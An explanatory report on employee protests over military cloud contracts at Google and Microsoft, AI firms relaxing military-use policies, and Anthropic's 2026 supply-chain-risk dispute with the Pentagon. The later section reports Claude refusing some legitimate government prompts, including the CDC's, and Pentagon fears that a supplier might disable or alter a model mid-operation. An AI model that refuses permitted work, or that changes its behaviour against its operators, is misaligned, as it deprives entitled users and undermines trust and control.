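Most companies would probably dismiss someone for occupying an executive's office. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, went further and told staff that the company was not a place to "fight over disruptive issues or debate politics". That was a clear change from 2018, when he let the Project Maven contract lapse after thousands of employees had signed a letter opposing it. Google's staff had less leverage by 2024. Far fewer of them were protesting, and the company had cut about 12,000 jobs the year before.

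### The DeepMind letter

In May 2024 about 200 staff at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, signed an internal letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organisations. They made up roughly 5% of the laboratory. *Time* magazine revealed the letter in August. When DeepMind's founders sold the laboratory to Google in 2014, they reportedly made it a condition that armed forces would never use its technology, but by the time of the letter Google Cloud was selling DeepMind's models to its customers.

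The signers cited reports about Nimbus but wrote that their concern was not with any particular conflict. They argued that military work was incompatible with Google's AI principles and damaged DeepMind's standing as a leader in responsible AI. They asked Google to investigate whether armed forces and weapons makers were using its cloud, to cut off their access to DeepMind's technology, and to set up a body to prevent such use in the future.

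DeepMind's chief operating officer told staff that the laboratory would not build AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and referred them to Google Cloud's terms of service. Google's president of global affairs, Kent Walker, gave a similar assurance at a staff meeting that October. Neither executive addressed the adjusted terms. Google met none of the three requests. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a DeepMind engineer who resigned in October 2026 still cited Nimbus.

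### No Azure for Apartheid and the dismissals at Microsoft

Hossam Nasr joined Microsoft in 2021 and worked on Azure. He told Lazare that he had not known the Israeli military used it, and that he helped start No Azure for Apartheid after finding out. In October 2024 he and a colleague, Abdo Mohamed, organised a vigil at Microsoft's headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Microsoft dismissed both men. They said the event resembled charity drives that the company allowed. Microsoft cited its internal policies and gave no details.

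Later protests were more disruptive. An engineer shouted at Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, during the keynote at the company's annual conference in May 2025, and protesters occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith, that August. By late September, a dozen employees had lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests, according to The New Arab. Microsoft told Lazare that it respects employees' right to express their views but that they must follow its policies and not disrupt its business.

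Shaad Hussain, a former employee of the networking equipment maker Cisco, told Lazare that the company went further in March 2025 by banning discussion of the "Middle East conflict" in company-wide forums. Hussain then confronted Cisco's chief executive on stage, and the company fired him.

### How Microsoft came to cut off Unit 8200

Microsoft's September 2025 decision is the best test of whether such campaigns work, because journalists, staff and investors all pressured the company in the months before it.

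| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January and February | Journalists report that the Israeli military relies heavily on Azure |
| 15 May | Microsoft announces that a review found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza |
| 1 July | 59 shareholders ask for a report on how well Microsoft detects misuse by customers |
| 6 August | The Guardian, +972 and Local Call report that an intelligence unit stores Palestinians' phone calls on Azure |
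| 15 August | Microsoft orders a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling |
| Late August | Protesters occupy Brad Smith's office |
| 25 September | Microsoft disables some of the Israeli defence ministry's cloud storage and AI services |
| 5 December | The shareholders' proposal wins 26% of the vote |

The August investigation concerned Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the US National Security Agency. According to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, the unit's commander met Nadella in 2021, and Microsoft engineers then helped build a separate area of Azure for the unit. The unit had kept the calls of tens of thousands of suspects on its own servers, and Azure allowed it to keep those of millions of people. By July 2025, Microsoft's data centres in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, or about 200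 million hours of audio, though the journalists could not tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. Three Israeli intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan deadly airstrikes in Gaza. Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was using Azure to surveil civilians.

The journalists deserve most of the credit for what followed. Microsoft ordered its second review nine days after they published and cut off the services 50 days after. In his email to staff, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith thanked the Guardian but did not mention the protests or the investors.

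Their earlier reports had achieved much less, probably because the claims were harder to check. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged in May that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own machines, so it had little chance of finding out whether Azure had contributed to a particular airstrike. The August report accused a named unit of mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's terms prohibit, and said where the data was stored.

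The second review confirmed parts of the story from Microsoft's own business records, including the parts about storage in the Netherlands. The investors' briefing, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, argues that the first review could have found the same evidence. Smith said that Microsoft does not look at its customers' data and that the Guardian's sources knew things the company could not. A storage record shows that an intelligence unit is keeping an enormous amount of data abroad, which should have prompted questions, but it does not show that the files are phone calls.

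The staff campaign had not achieved a cut-off in more than a year of protest. But it helped bring about the first review, which Microsoft said it carried out after hearing concerns from employees and the public. The protests probably also made it harder to answer the August report with another finding of "no evidence", though executives are unlikely to say so after protesters occupied their offices. Some employees may have contributed more by talking to reporters, since the August report drew on leaked internal documents and 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence.

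Investors probably had the least influence on the decision. The 59 shareholders held about $80 million in shares, roughly 0.002% of the company, and the vote came ten weeks after the cut-off. Still, 26% was high for an outside proposal. GeekWire reported that the adviser Institutional Shareholder Services had backed the proposal, which is rare for a first attempt. The result may have encouraged Microsoft to adopt the new rules it announced in June 2026.

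An older campaign that today's organisers admire followed a similar course. In 1970, Black employees of Polaroid began protesting against sales of the company's equipment to South Africa, where the government used it to make passbooks for enforcing apartheid. Polaroid left the country only in 1977, after the Boston Globe revealed that the company was still supplying the government.

### What the cut-off changed

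The decision seems to have done little to stop the surveillance. The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data* reported that, according to Israeli military officials, Unit 8200 had backed up its data beforehand and lost nothing. The Guardian, excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*, cited intelligence sources who said the unit planned to move the data to Amazon. This supports the replaceability argument. Microsoft also continued to sell cloud and AI services to Israel's defence ministry, and No Azure for Apartheid called the cut-off insufficient.

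The case had more effect inside Microsoft. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, the company promised stricter reviews before it signs national security contracts and closer attention to employees who hold foreign security clearances. It had already given staff a way to report misuse anonymously. The head of its Israeli business left around the same time. But Microsoft has not withdrawn its finding that there was no evidence of harm to people in Gaza, and the second review covered surveillance rather than airstrikes.

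### Why Google did not follow

The Nimbus contract already barred Google and Amazon from doing what Microsoft did. They may not suspend Israel's access even if it violates their terms of service, according to Guardian reporting excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent, unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract*. Israeli officials asked for this clause because they feared the companies might give in to employees or shareholders. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink* reports that a breach would bring heavy financial penalties, and that Google and Amazon beat Microsoft to the contract partly because they were willing to accept such conditions.

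The protesters at Google therefore faced a much harder task. Microsoft could switch off a few subscriptions and keep the rest of its Israeli business, whereas Google would have had to break a contract and pay for the breach. That does not excuse Google, whose lawyers had explained the terms before it bid. But it means employees can best influence a contract like Nimbus before the company signs it, when few of them are likely to know about it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in *Google and Amazon* (2026) that neither Google nor Amazon had taken meaningful action on Nimbus as of April 2026.

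### Staff who supported the work

Employees who favoured the contracts have said much less in public. The clearest evidence of support comes from Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures*, cite sources who said some employees in Tel Aviv felt torn after 7 October between their duties to Microsoft and their support for the military. Several people who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists. Executives at headquarters worried that some staff in Israel had not been open about what they knew.

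The case for the work comes mainly from Israeli intelligence officers. Several told +972 that the phone archive had saved lives by helping to prevent attacks. That may well be true, but it does not show that the unit needed to record millions of people who were not suspects. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good reason, it found one in the archive.

The Anti-Defamation League and its investment affiliate JLens also complained of bias, saying that the shareholder proposal targeted Israel (ADL, 2025). The war in Gaza had clearly prompted the proposal, but its text asked about misuse by customers in general, and the investors' briefing also criticised Microsoft's record in China, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

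Most employees neither protested nor defended the contracts. Their silence could mean agreement, indifference or fear of dismissal.

### Why Ukraine and Gaza led technologists in different directions

Many people saw Ukraine as the victim of an invasion and judged Israel by how it fought in Gaza and ruled the West Bank. Supporters of Israel reply that it too was attacked, on 7 October. But the protesters mainly objected to the killing and surveillance of civilians, which the laws of war restrict regardless of who started the fighting.

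The protesters also differed from Yaroslav Azhnyuk and Nazar Bigun, the founders of two Ukrainian drone software companies, who were defending their own country and had chosen to make weapons. Most of the protesters worked in America or Britain on general-purpose products and learned later that an army was a customer. A Cisco worker told Lazare that colleagues often said they "didn't sign up to help kill people". The founders' closest counterparts here are the Israeli engineers at Microsoft who had served in Unit 8200, because national loyalty drew both groups towards military work.

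In 2022 Microsoft promised Ukraine free technology worth more than $400 million in total, including cloud services that kept government data out of reach of Russian missiles, and no staff campaign comparable to the Gaza protests followed. The comparison is rough because much of that help was for civilian government and cyber defence. Even so, it suggests that many of those who protested over Gaza objected to a particular customer and what it was doing, rather than to helping any country at war. The DeepMind signers, however, opposed military contracts in general, so their argument would also apply to Ukraine.

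An engineer who sympathises with Ukraine and objects to Israel's conduct can act on both views by joining a drone company in Kyiv. Acting on both views is much harder for an engineer who works on a product like Azure, because executives choose the customers and any improvement to the product's translation or speech recognition reaches all of them.

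## How AI companies opened their models to armed forces, 2024 and 2025

The leading AI companies opened their products to armed forces in little more than a year. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, and Anthropic, Meta and Google had all loosened their own rules by February 2025. That summer the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Google removed its promise not to build weapons, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta kept written bans on weapons, at least for ordinary customers.

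### The old and new rules

Three of the companies changed or made exceptions to their usage policies, the published rules on what customers may do with a product. Google changed its AI principles, which had limited what Google itself would build.

| Company and date | Ordinary rule before | What changed | What stayed forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 January 2024 | No "weapons development" and no "military and warfare" | Deleted "military and warfare" | Harming people; developing or using weapons |
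| Anthropic, June 2024 | No weapons and no "battlefield management applications" | Let selected agencies use its models for foreign intelligence analysis | Designing or using weapons, disinformation, censorship, malicious cyber operations |
| Meta, 4 November 2024 | No "military, warfare" or espionage uses and no weapon development | Made an exception for US defence agencies and their contractors | The same uses, for everyone without an exception |
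| Google, 4 February 2025 | No weapons and no surveillance that violates international norms | Deleted both promises | Illegal uses, and whatever the terms of each product prohibit |

### OpenAI's narrower ban and its deal with Anduril

OpenAI removed its ban on military use without announcing it, and The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed the change two days later. A spokesperson, Niko Felix, first said that OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember, such as "Don't harm others". In a later email he added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) describes the January update as "clearer" and does not give national security work as a reason. But the old ban was clearer about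 military use, and Felix declined to say whether the new rule against harm covered all of it.

Most military work involves neither developing nor firing weapons. An analyst might ask a chatbot to summarise intercepted messages and list the buildings they mention, and a commander might later bomb one of them. OpenAI's old policy plainly forbade this use of its model. Under the new one, the company could argue that the analyst had used the model to read messages and somebody else had used the weapon. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept that such an argument would be "disingenuous", because a weapon is part of a larger system that includes command and control. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers on risks including military use, said language models were too inaccurate for warfare and would probably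 add to civilian casualties.

The following week, Palazzolo pointed out in the newsletter *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower ban could open the defence market to OpenAI, since the armed forces could now use its models to interpret data or write software.

OpenAI went further on 4 December 2024, when it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American company that makes drones, interceptors and surveillance towers. OpenAI's models would help Anduril's systems detect, assess and respond to drones attacking American forces. OpenAI said the work was consistent with its policy because it did not involve systems designed to harm others. Yet the policy still banned using its service to develop or use weapons or to destroy property, and a system that shoots down drones does both. OpenAI was evidently treating the rule as a ban on harming people. That is a reasonable line to draw,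 since the target is a machine and the purpose is to protect soldiers, but customers could not have learned of it from the policy.

By the end of October 2025, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) had extended the ban on developing and using weapons to cover procuring them. The policies also banned automating high-stakes national security decisions without human review. Taken literally, this second ban is stricter than the Pentagon's directive, which does not require a person to approve each attack. But a separately negotiated contract can set different terms.

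### Meta's exception

Unlike ChatGPT, Meta's Llama models can be downloaded and run on anyone's own computer. Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, written for a model released in July 2023, prohibited "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024), Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could now use Llama. Meta's partners in this work included Anduril, Palantir and the arms maker Lockheed Martin.

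Some of the uses Clegg listed were far from combat. Oracle, for example, was using Llama to combine aircraft maintenance documents so technicians could find faults faster. Scale AI was adapting it to help national security teams with "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is much closer to choosing targets. Clegg said governments should deploy AI ethically and in line with international law, but did not rule out any military use.

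The announcement made an exception to Meta's ban on military uses, according to a New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald, and the terms for the company's Llama 4 models, released in 2025, still prohibit such uses. A government agency that wants an exception has to write to Meta, which decides case by case, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. Meta cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces, according to the same page, so it cannot check how an approved agency uses the model.

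Meta also cannot stop people from using Llama without permission. Its rule against military use, like that of ArduPilot, the free drone autopilot, had mainly restrained people willing to obey it. Three days before Clegg's announcement, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers, some with ties to the People's Liberation Army, had used Llama 2 to build a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They hoped it could eventually help with intelligence analysis and command decisions, according to GZERO Media.

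Meta soon extended the exception to Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In September 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) announced its extension to France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union. Llama is a general-purpose technology that an army can download, but by then Meta and Anduril were also developing wearable devices specifically for American soldiers. Kaplan described this work as the largest effort of its kind to improve soldiers' perception and decision-making.

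### Anthropic, Palantir and intelligence work

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allowed narrower uses and explained more of what it was doing. Its *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, allowed the company to adjust its usual restrictions in contracts with governments if it judged the safeguards adequate. That month Anthropic announced exceptions that let carefully selected agencies use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as exposing sabotage campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. Anthropic argued that such warnings could give diplomats time to prevent an attack.

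The ordinary policy banned producing, modifying or designing weapons. It also banned "battlefield management applications", but only as an example in a clause against targeting or tracking people without their consent. A narrow reader of that clause might conclude that the policy allowed software for moving ammunition around a battlefield.

On 7 November 2024, Anthropic and Palantir announced in a joint press release that American intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. It was hosted on Amazon's cloud in an environment approved for information classified up to secret. According to the release, Claude would search large amounts of data for patterns, speed up document review, and help officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations" while leaving the decisions to them. The release did not mention the exceptions or the ban on weapons.

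Anthropic banned customers from using Claude to design or fire weapons. Palantir was therefore an awkward partner, because it also supplied the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software. Intelligence analysis contributes to attacks by helping to find and identify targets, so an analyst's report may end up in a target file even if the analyst didn't intend it. Anthropic's general policy relied on monitoring to catch violations, and monitoring is presumably much harder on a classified network.

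Anthropic (2025) updated its general policy the following September. It added a section banning attacks on computers and networks and kept the limits on surveillance and tracking.

### Google's deleted pledge

Google's 2018 principles, written after the revolt over Project Maven, included a list headed "AI applications we will not pursue". *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) confirmed from screenshots that the list had been removed. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the new principles instead promised "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" to keep the work in line with, among other things, international law and human rights.

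Under the old promise, outsiders could check fairly easily whether Google was building weapons, but the new one depends on Google's judgement of what is appropriate. In Google's *Responsible AI*, the post that accompanied the change, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that the company would assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks" and consider whether a customer needed specially built technology or only a widely available product. The post did not mention weapons or that Google had deleted anything. Hassabis had signed the 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, and the laboratory he runs had signed the 2018 pledge.

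Google still had terms of service for its products, but these were a weaker assurance than a public promise about what the whole company would never do, because Google had already agreed to replace its ordinary terms in the Nimbus contract with Israel.

### The Pentagon contracts and the new lieutenant colonels

In *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, Biddle (2026) dates all four of the $200 million contracts to July 2025, though the Pentagon had announced OpenAI's in mid-June. The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The $200 million was the maximum for each contract, so a company could receive much less.

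The public learned little about the work at the time. Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said soldiers needed 21st-century technology to defeat 21st-century threats. Google said its tools would help the Pentagon "address defense challenges" and adopt AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. An engineer at Google could not have learned from either statement whether the tools were for ordering spare parts or planning attacks.

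Some executives also joined the army. On 13 June 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned four men as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the army part-time on technology. They were Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research; and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, who had spoken for Palantir when it announced the deal with Anthropic. The men took the oath in combat uniform at a base in Arlington, Virginia, a scene that Lazare treats as a symbol of the industry's alliance with the Trump administration.

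Three of the four officers still worked for companies that were seeking or doing military business, which created a conflict of interest. The Army said they would not work on matters that could benefit their employers. That may prevent the most blatant favours, but an officer who advises generals on what AI can do still influences what they will want to buy. The commissions also made it harder for employees of Meta or OpenAI to think of military work as something a distant sales department did.

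### How employees reacted

The clearest protest inside OpenAI was over its deal with Anduril. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that employees had questioned it on an internal forum within hours of the announcement. Some asked how OpenAI could make sure the software would not help shoot down aircraft carrying people. Others supported the partnership. Managers answered the questions and went ahead with the deal.

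At Google, the president of the Alphabet Workers Union, Parul Koul, criticised the company for dropping its pledge without consulting employees. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff had sought to join a union, partly because of the deleted pledge and Google's ties to Israel. That was more than the 200 who had signed the DeepMind staff letter in 2024, but far fewer than the thousands who had opposed Maven. There is little public record of what staff at Anthropic and Meta thought.

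Employees had good reason to keep quiet. Hays (2024) reported in *The new 'land grab' for AI companies* that layoffs after the pandemic had discouraged protest across the industry. Google had also made organising harder. Laura Nolan, who had resigned over Maven, told Beatrice Nolan that the company responded to the employee revolt over that project by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The changes also came in small steps, and it is harder for employees to organise against a line removed from a usage policy than against a contract to analyse drone footage.

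### Why the companies changed their rules

The war in Ukraine is the least convincing of the usual explanations for the timing. OpenAI changed its policy almost two years after the full-scale invasion, and Meta wrote its ban on military uses of Llama 2 17 months after it. Clegg's post, Kaplan's, Google's and the joint release from Anthropic and Palantir do not mention Ukraine. Kaplan did not name it among the allies that could use Llama, although it was the friendly country with the most immediate use for military AI. The war may still have mattered indirectly. It made defence work more respectable among technologists and showed how dangerous cheap drones were, which helped create the market for systems like Anduril's.

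The companies talked much more about China. Clegg argued that the world would settle on an open standard for AI and that it should be American rather than Chinese. Google wrote of a "global competition" for leadership in AI. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that democracies needed AI to defeat "autocratic adversaries". Amodei may well believe this, but rivalry with China does not explain why the companies lifted their bans when they did, because it was already intense when they wrote the bans.

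Meta also had its own reason to talk about China, because its openness had just helped Chinese military researchers and Washington might have responded by restricting the release of open models. Meyer (2024) connected the announcement to Meta's effort to persuade the US government that open-source AI served national security. Giving the Pentagon access would support that argument.

Donald Trump's return to power came too late to have started the shift. OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their rules months before the election of 5 November 2024, and Meta made its announcement the day before it. Palantir's customers could use Claude from early November, so Anthropic and Palantir must have been preparing the deal well before the result was known. The new administration better explains Google's decision. Fortune (2025) noted that the company changed its principles just weeks after Sundar Pichai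 attended Trump's inauguration.

Money fits the dates better as an explanation, though the first contracts were small for the largest companies. Google's parent, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, so even the full $200 million would have been less than 0.1% of that. Meta did not charge agencies for Llama. The attraction was the business that might follow. An investor, Erica Brescia, told Hays that Pentagon contracts can bring in money for years and help a company defend its market position. AI companies were spending enormous sums on their models and needed customers who could pay. Language models had also only recently become good enough to interest the armed forces, so the earlier bans had lost the companies little business. One AI executive described the rush for military business to Hays as "a massive land grab", but said most AI products were still "not that useful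 yet".

A former Pentagon official told her that some suppliers try to stay out of the kill chain, but their concerns sometimes fade as the sums of money grow: "Once you get in, you want to expand." OpenAI fits that description, since it began with cybersecurity tools and was working on defences against drones within a year.

Competition probably made each change easier for the next company. None publicly cited a rival's decision as its reason, and Meta and Anthropic announced their deals only three days apart, too close together for one to have copied the other. But Anthropic later boasted of having been the first leading AI company on the government's classified networks, which suggests that it cared about being early. When Google acted in February 2025, Manyika and Hassabis observed in their post that many organisations and governments were developing AI for national security, among other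 fields. This comes close to the replaceability argument, which was stronger than it would have been a year earlier because Google's three main American competitors were by then supplying the Pentagon or its contractors.

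## Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response in 2026

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its remaining restrictions on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic gave up most of them, but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it shuts the supplier out of defence work. A judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September.

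### The two limits and the work Anthropic accepted

Much of the public record comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they also had Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In 2024, Anthropic's exceptions for government agencies ruled out malicious cyber operations, but by January 2026 the usage policy for the Pentagon's suppliers allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations.

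Anthropic gave different reasons for the two limits it kept. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an analyst might lawfully read one stranger's public posts, while a model could read everybody's and compile a file on each person. Better models would weaken the objection about reliability but strengthen the one about surveillance.

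Both limits covered things the law might allow. The Pentagon's directive permits autonomous weapons, so a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not have ruled them out. But the limits still allowed a lot of work close to combat. As Anthropic described them, neither limit would have stopped Claude from helping to find and rank targets if a person approved each strike.

Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the limits. Lin found that they were purely contractual and that the company could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the software could not block anything. The limits therefore depended on the Pentagon honoring the contract. This made them a weak safeguard, and makes it harder to argue that they gave Anthropic control over military operations.

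### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument, as Hegseth made it, was that the president and the American people should direct the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case. It argued that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a use of AI, but neither can easily change a supplier's terms. If every supplier added its own conditions, the armed forces would have to follow private rules written by people nobody had elected.

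According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. Accepting the limits could still have caused it problems, because somebody has to interpret them, possibly in the middle of an operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. A commander could not reasonably rely on a weapon or an intelligence tool on those terms. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but the offer to grant exceptions by phone gave Michael some reason to worry.

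The second argument was about reliability. A model that refused an unexpected request during a battle could get people killed, even if nobody at Anthropic intended it. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles and refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that such restrictions had stopped Claude "on more than one occasion" from doing what government users asked.

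The best-documented case involved a civilian agency, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which presumably could not tell a disease researcher from someone seeking a weapon. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with the result. The case still supports the Pentagon's general point that safeguards against misuse can also block legitimate work. The legal publication Lawfare, which thought the designation had serious legal problems, agreed that Claude raised "some concerning vendor reliability issues".

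These two complaints needed different remedies. Removing a clause from a contract would settle who decides but would not change how Anthropic had trained the model. To reduce unexpected refusals, the Pentagon would need to test Claude thoroughly, have Anthropic retrain it, or buy another model.

### What the emails show

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic* that the emails between Amodei and Michael became public on 30 June 2026. They run from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. The talks had begun in autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". This was a version of the "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's own rules forbid it.

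In a memorandum on 9 January, Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. One section was headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The order left Michael little room to compromise, since an exception for Anthropic would have broken a rule his superior had just announced.

Six days later Amodei sent detailed proposals for the two limits. He wrote that they were based on Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and were "not second-guessing" the department's expertise in running operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. Lin described the private exchanges as consistently respectful.

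The two sides were much less polite in public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. News outlets described the negotiations, citing people familiar with them, and quoted Hegseth as saying that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Each side complained to the other about the coverage.

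### The deadline and the designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

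Lin later treated these threats as contradictory, because one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that it was essential. But a company can be both, since the more an army depends on a product, the more it has to fear from a supplier it does not trust. The threats are harder to reconcile with the claim that Claude itself might be compromised, because the Pentagon would be unlikely to compel a company to supply software it believed was sabotaged.

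Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic could not agree "in good conscience". At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the armed forces could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have forced a company like Amazon, whose cloud hosted Claude for defence agencies, to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

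Agencies began to comply within hours. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and the State Department told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic. The Treasury and the nuclear weapons agency followed over the next few days.

Michael completed the written justification afterwards, on 2 March, the next working day. In a four-page memorandum, he argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. He wrote that the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms, became "increasingly hostile" in the press and questioned the use of Claude in active operations. Hegseth signed the designations on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but no deal followed.

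Hegseth's letter reached Anthropic on 4 March, and the company sued in two courts on 9 March. It needed two cases because challenges under the newer law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while a challenge to the other designation and to Trump's order had to begin in a district court. Anthropic (2026) stated in its appeal brief that it did not receive the formal determination under the second law until 19 March, after it had sued.

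On 26 March, Lin suspended all the measures before her, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the Pentagon's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As a result, Anthropic could keep working for other agencies but could not sign new defence contracts, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

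### Claude in military operations

The D.C. Circuit's April order confirms that the Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, but the court record gives few details about that use (reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

One operation became part of the dispute. Michael told the court that an Anthropic executive, talking to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software, had questioned Claude's use in the operation. The D.C. Circuit described a disagreement over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred Claude's use in an ongoing operation overseas, and held that the disagreement had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

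Lin read the same incident differently. She noted that the government's record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop Claude from being used. Amodei had also told the Pentagon, before it acted, that the company did not object. One executive's question is weak evidence that a supplier will obstruct an operation, though officers in the middle of one would understandably dislike being asked.

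Lin did not name the operation or explain what Claude did in it. Use in an operation could mean summarising reports for a planner or proposing targets, which contribute to an attack in very different ways.

The Pentagon also kept using Claude after it called Anthropic a threat. Hegseth ordered the company to keep providing its services for up to six months, and a memorandum of 5 March gave Pentagon offices 180 days to remove them. A gradual withdrawal is sensible if replacing the software quickly would endanger soldiers, but it also suggests that the Pentagon did not expect Claude to sabotage an operation in the meantime.

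### Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. Her central finding was that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. She relied heavily on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement, and Michael had repeatedly cited the public quarrel in his memorandum as a reason to distrust the company.

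The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin was not persuaded. The two limits had been in place for two years. During that time the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for secret work and praised Claude, and nobody had recorded any concern about supply chain risk before the dispute became public.

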